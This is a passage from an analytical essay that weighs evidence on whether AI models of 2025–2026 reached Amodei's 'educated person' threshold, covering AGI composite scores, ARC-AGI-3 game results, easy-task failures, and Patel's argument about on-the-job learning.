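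A sum lets strength in one domain make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% and still has a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, built a stricter measure from the generalised mean of the ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains count for more, and at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single zero brings the whole score to zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (The paper starts from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%.)

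The objection is sound, but the 24% depends heavily on the value Fourati substitutes for a score of zero. A true zero would make the mean zero across half the range of p, so Fourati uses 0.000001 instead. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from about 16% to about 39%, though it is hard to say how a model's memory would differ between the two floors.

A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is well beyond a college degree, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for an ordinary graduate. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean "a little over half an educated person". The total hardly matters for reading C, because one missing ability is enough to fail it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on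 many tasks, and finds, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, that this claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. "Many tasks" is also a weaker standard than Amodei's "across the board".

The 57% score is for a 2025 model. In August 2026, as the forecast window closed, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models. The evidence on 2026 models covers individual abilities separately.

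### Mathematics and coffee mugs

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the AGI score cannot reflect later gains in that subject. By July 2026, within the forecast period, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to a passing mention in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. An educated person without specialist training could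 not have made progress on nearly any of them.

However, the models sometimes fail at tasks that an educated person finds easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts written to be easy for people and embarrassing for a model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

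These figures exaggerate how often a model fails at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam consists of known weaknesses. Requiring consistency also lowers anyone's score. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with random slips, gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

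The best score on the exam overstates what models could do within the forecast window, though. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistent score, 92.4%, but OpenAI released that model three months after the window closed. The mistakes that shaped the exam came from models available within the window. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions on visual tasks that ordinary people solve reliably, also found consistent weaknesses. In August 2026 the models probably still saw less reliably than a sighted adult of any education, which counts against reading C but would hardly come up in a typed conversation.

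### Learning an unfamiliar game

GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests this with 135 small computer games that come without instructions. Players, human or AI, have to find out what the buttons do, work out the goal, and apply what they have learned to the next level.

In the spring of 2026, the leading models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined 160 replays to find out why. The models usually identified what a button did but failed to work out a rule from it. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified that one button rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two actions to paint the target picture. Both models also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as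 Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes Opus won a level by luck with a wrong theory, then kept applying it on the next level and got stuck.

Scores rose very quickly after that and also came to depend on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the alternative, a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses long histories.

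| Model | Released in the forecast window? | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | No (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

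The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different setups. In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large gain for two models released within months of each other. OpenAI had already reported in July that Sol's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning.

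The adapter seems the fairer setup for a comparison with people, since a human player doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. It made a huge difference, and Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort switched off. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The human standard requires only that at least two untrained people solved each game, so a typical graduate might not finish them all.

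Under either setup, the best models released in the forecast window seem to have fallen well short of people at the games, and GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month after the window closed, caught up. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive. But he denied that success on the games proves AGI, and he expected trouble with open-ended real tasks, where nobody can check an answer automatically.

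### Patel's video editors

Patel's complaint was also about real tasks. In the February 2026 interview, he told Amodei "You were right" about the educated-person threshold, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. His verdict came halfway through the forecast window and was based on an impression rather than a test. His complaint is more interesting because it concerns how much the forecast mattered.

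Patel blames the models' inability to learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and they are far more useful after six months than on their first day. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach it to do better. He still hires people for this task, even though its input and output are both text, which should suit a language model perfectly.

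He scorned the excuse that adoption is slow. Companies hire people constantly, and he argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. It can read all of a company's files in minutes, and a company that has vetted one copy can hire any number of others.

Even so, Amodei thought adoption was a real obstacle. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is very easy to set up, yet large companies start using it months after start-ups do. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to explain the cost and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. He also said the models couldn't yet use a computer reliably. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, and he thought they had to rise further. He thus partly conceded Patel's point that customers aren't the only problem, and he said outright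 that he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI".

Amodei argued that a model can do much of its learning inside the context window. A million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person, and a coding agent that reads a company's code takes in at once what a new engineer might need six months to absorb. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei answered that a model editing video could study past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and question Patel and his staff. He expected an AI to match an editor with six months' experience at about the time powerful AI arrives. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve on-the-job learning itself within a year or two.

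Later results support Amodei on computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 75 minutes per task, and that its successor scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. The forecast period therefore ended with a leading model still failing about a third of the tasks. An office worker who failed that often would need constant checking.

Models did well on one benchmark of paid work and badly on another. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied just under half the time, and by December GPT-5.2 did so about 71% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including video animation, architecture and game development.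 In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Both sets of results are from the first five months of the forecast window, and later results are incomplete. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes.

Neither benchmark tests on-the-job learning, because the worker gets the instructions and files at the start and delivers once. Neither man's argument explains the 2.5% result. A freelancer on a single project hasn't spent six months learning the client's tastes either, so the ability Patel says is missing can't be why the agents failed. Slow adoption can't be the reason, since the agents were given the work. In late 2025, at least, many models weren't good enough at long jobs with visual results.

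The ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to Amodei's view of learning, since a model that kept its own reasoning learned new games about as well as people do. But a game lasts for hundreds of moves and has fixed rules, while an editor works for months for someone whose tastes change and who often can't describe them. Patel's explanation is still more convincing for jobs like this.

### The thresholds he set aside

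In 2023, Amodei separated educated conversation from three other thresholds: taking over most AI research, seriously changing the economy and endangering humanity's survival. He was right to do so, because the models of August 2026 appear to have reached none of those three.

AI research came closest. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months before. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. A company may also misjudge how much AI speeds it up. Patel reminded Amodei of a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive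 with AI but got about 20% less done. Even if the 26% estimate is accurate, it is well short of "most", though the steep rise since February suggests that Claude may soon lead most of the work.

Existential danger is much harder to score. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that in November Anthropic judged its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns novel weapons. He agreed, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump.

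Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure for a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year, and at the third-quarter rate Anthropic's annual revenue would be about 0.14% of that. The comparison understates how much work the models do, because using them costs far less than paying a person for the same task, and Anthropic is only one of several suppliers. But even at ten times that share, people would still do nearly all paid work.
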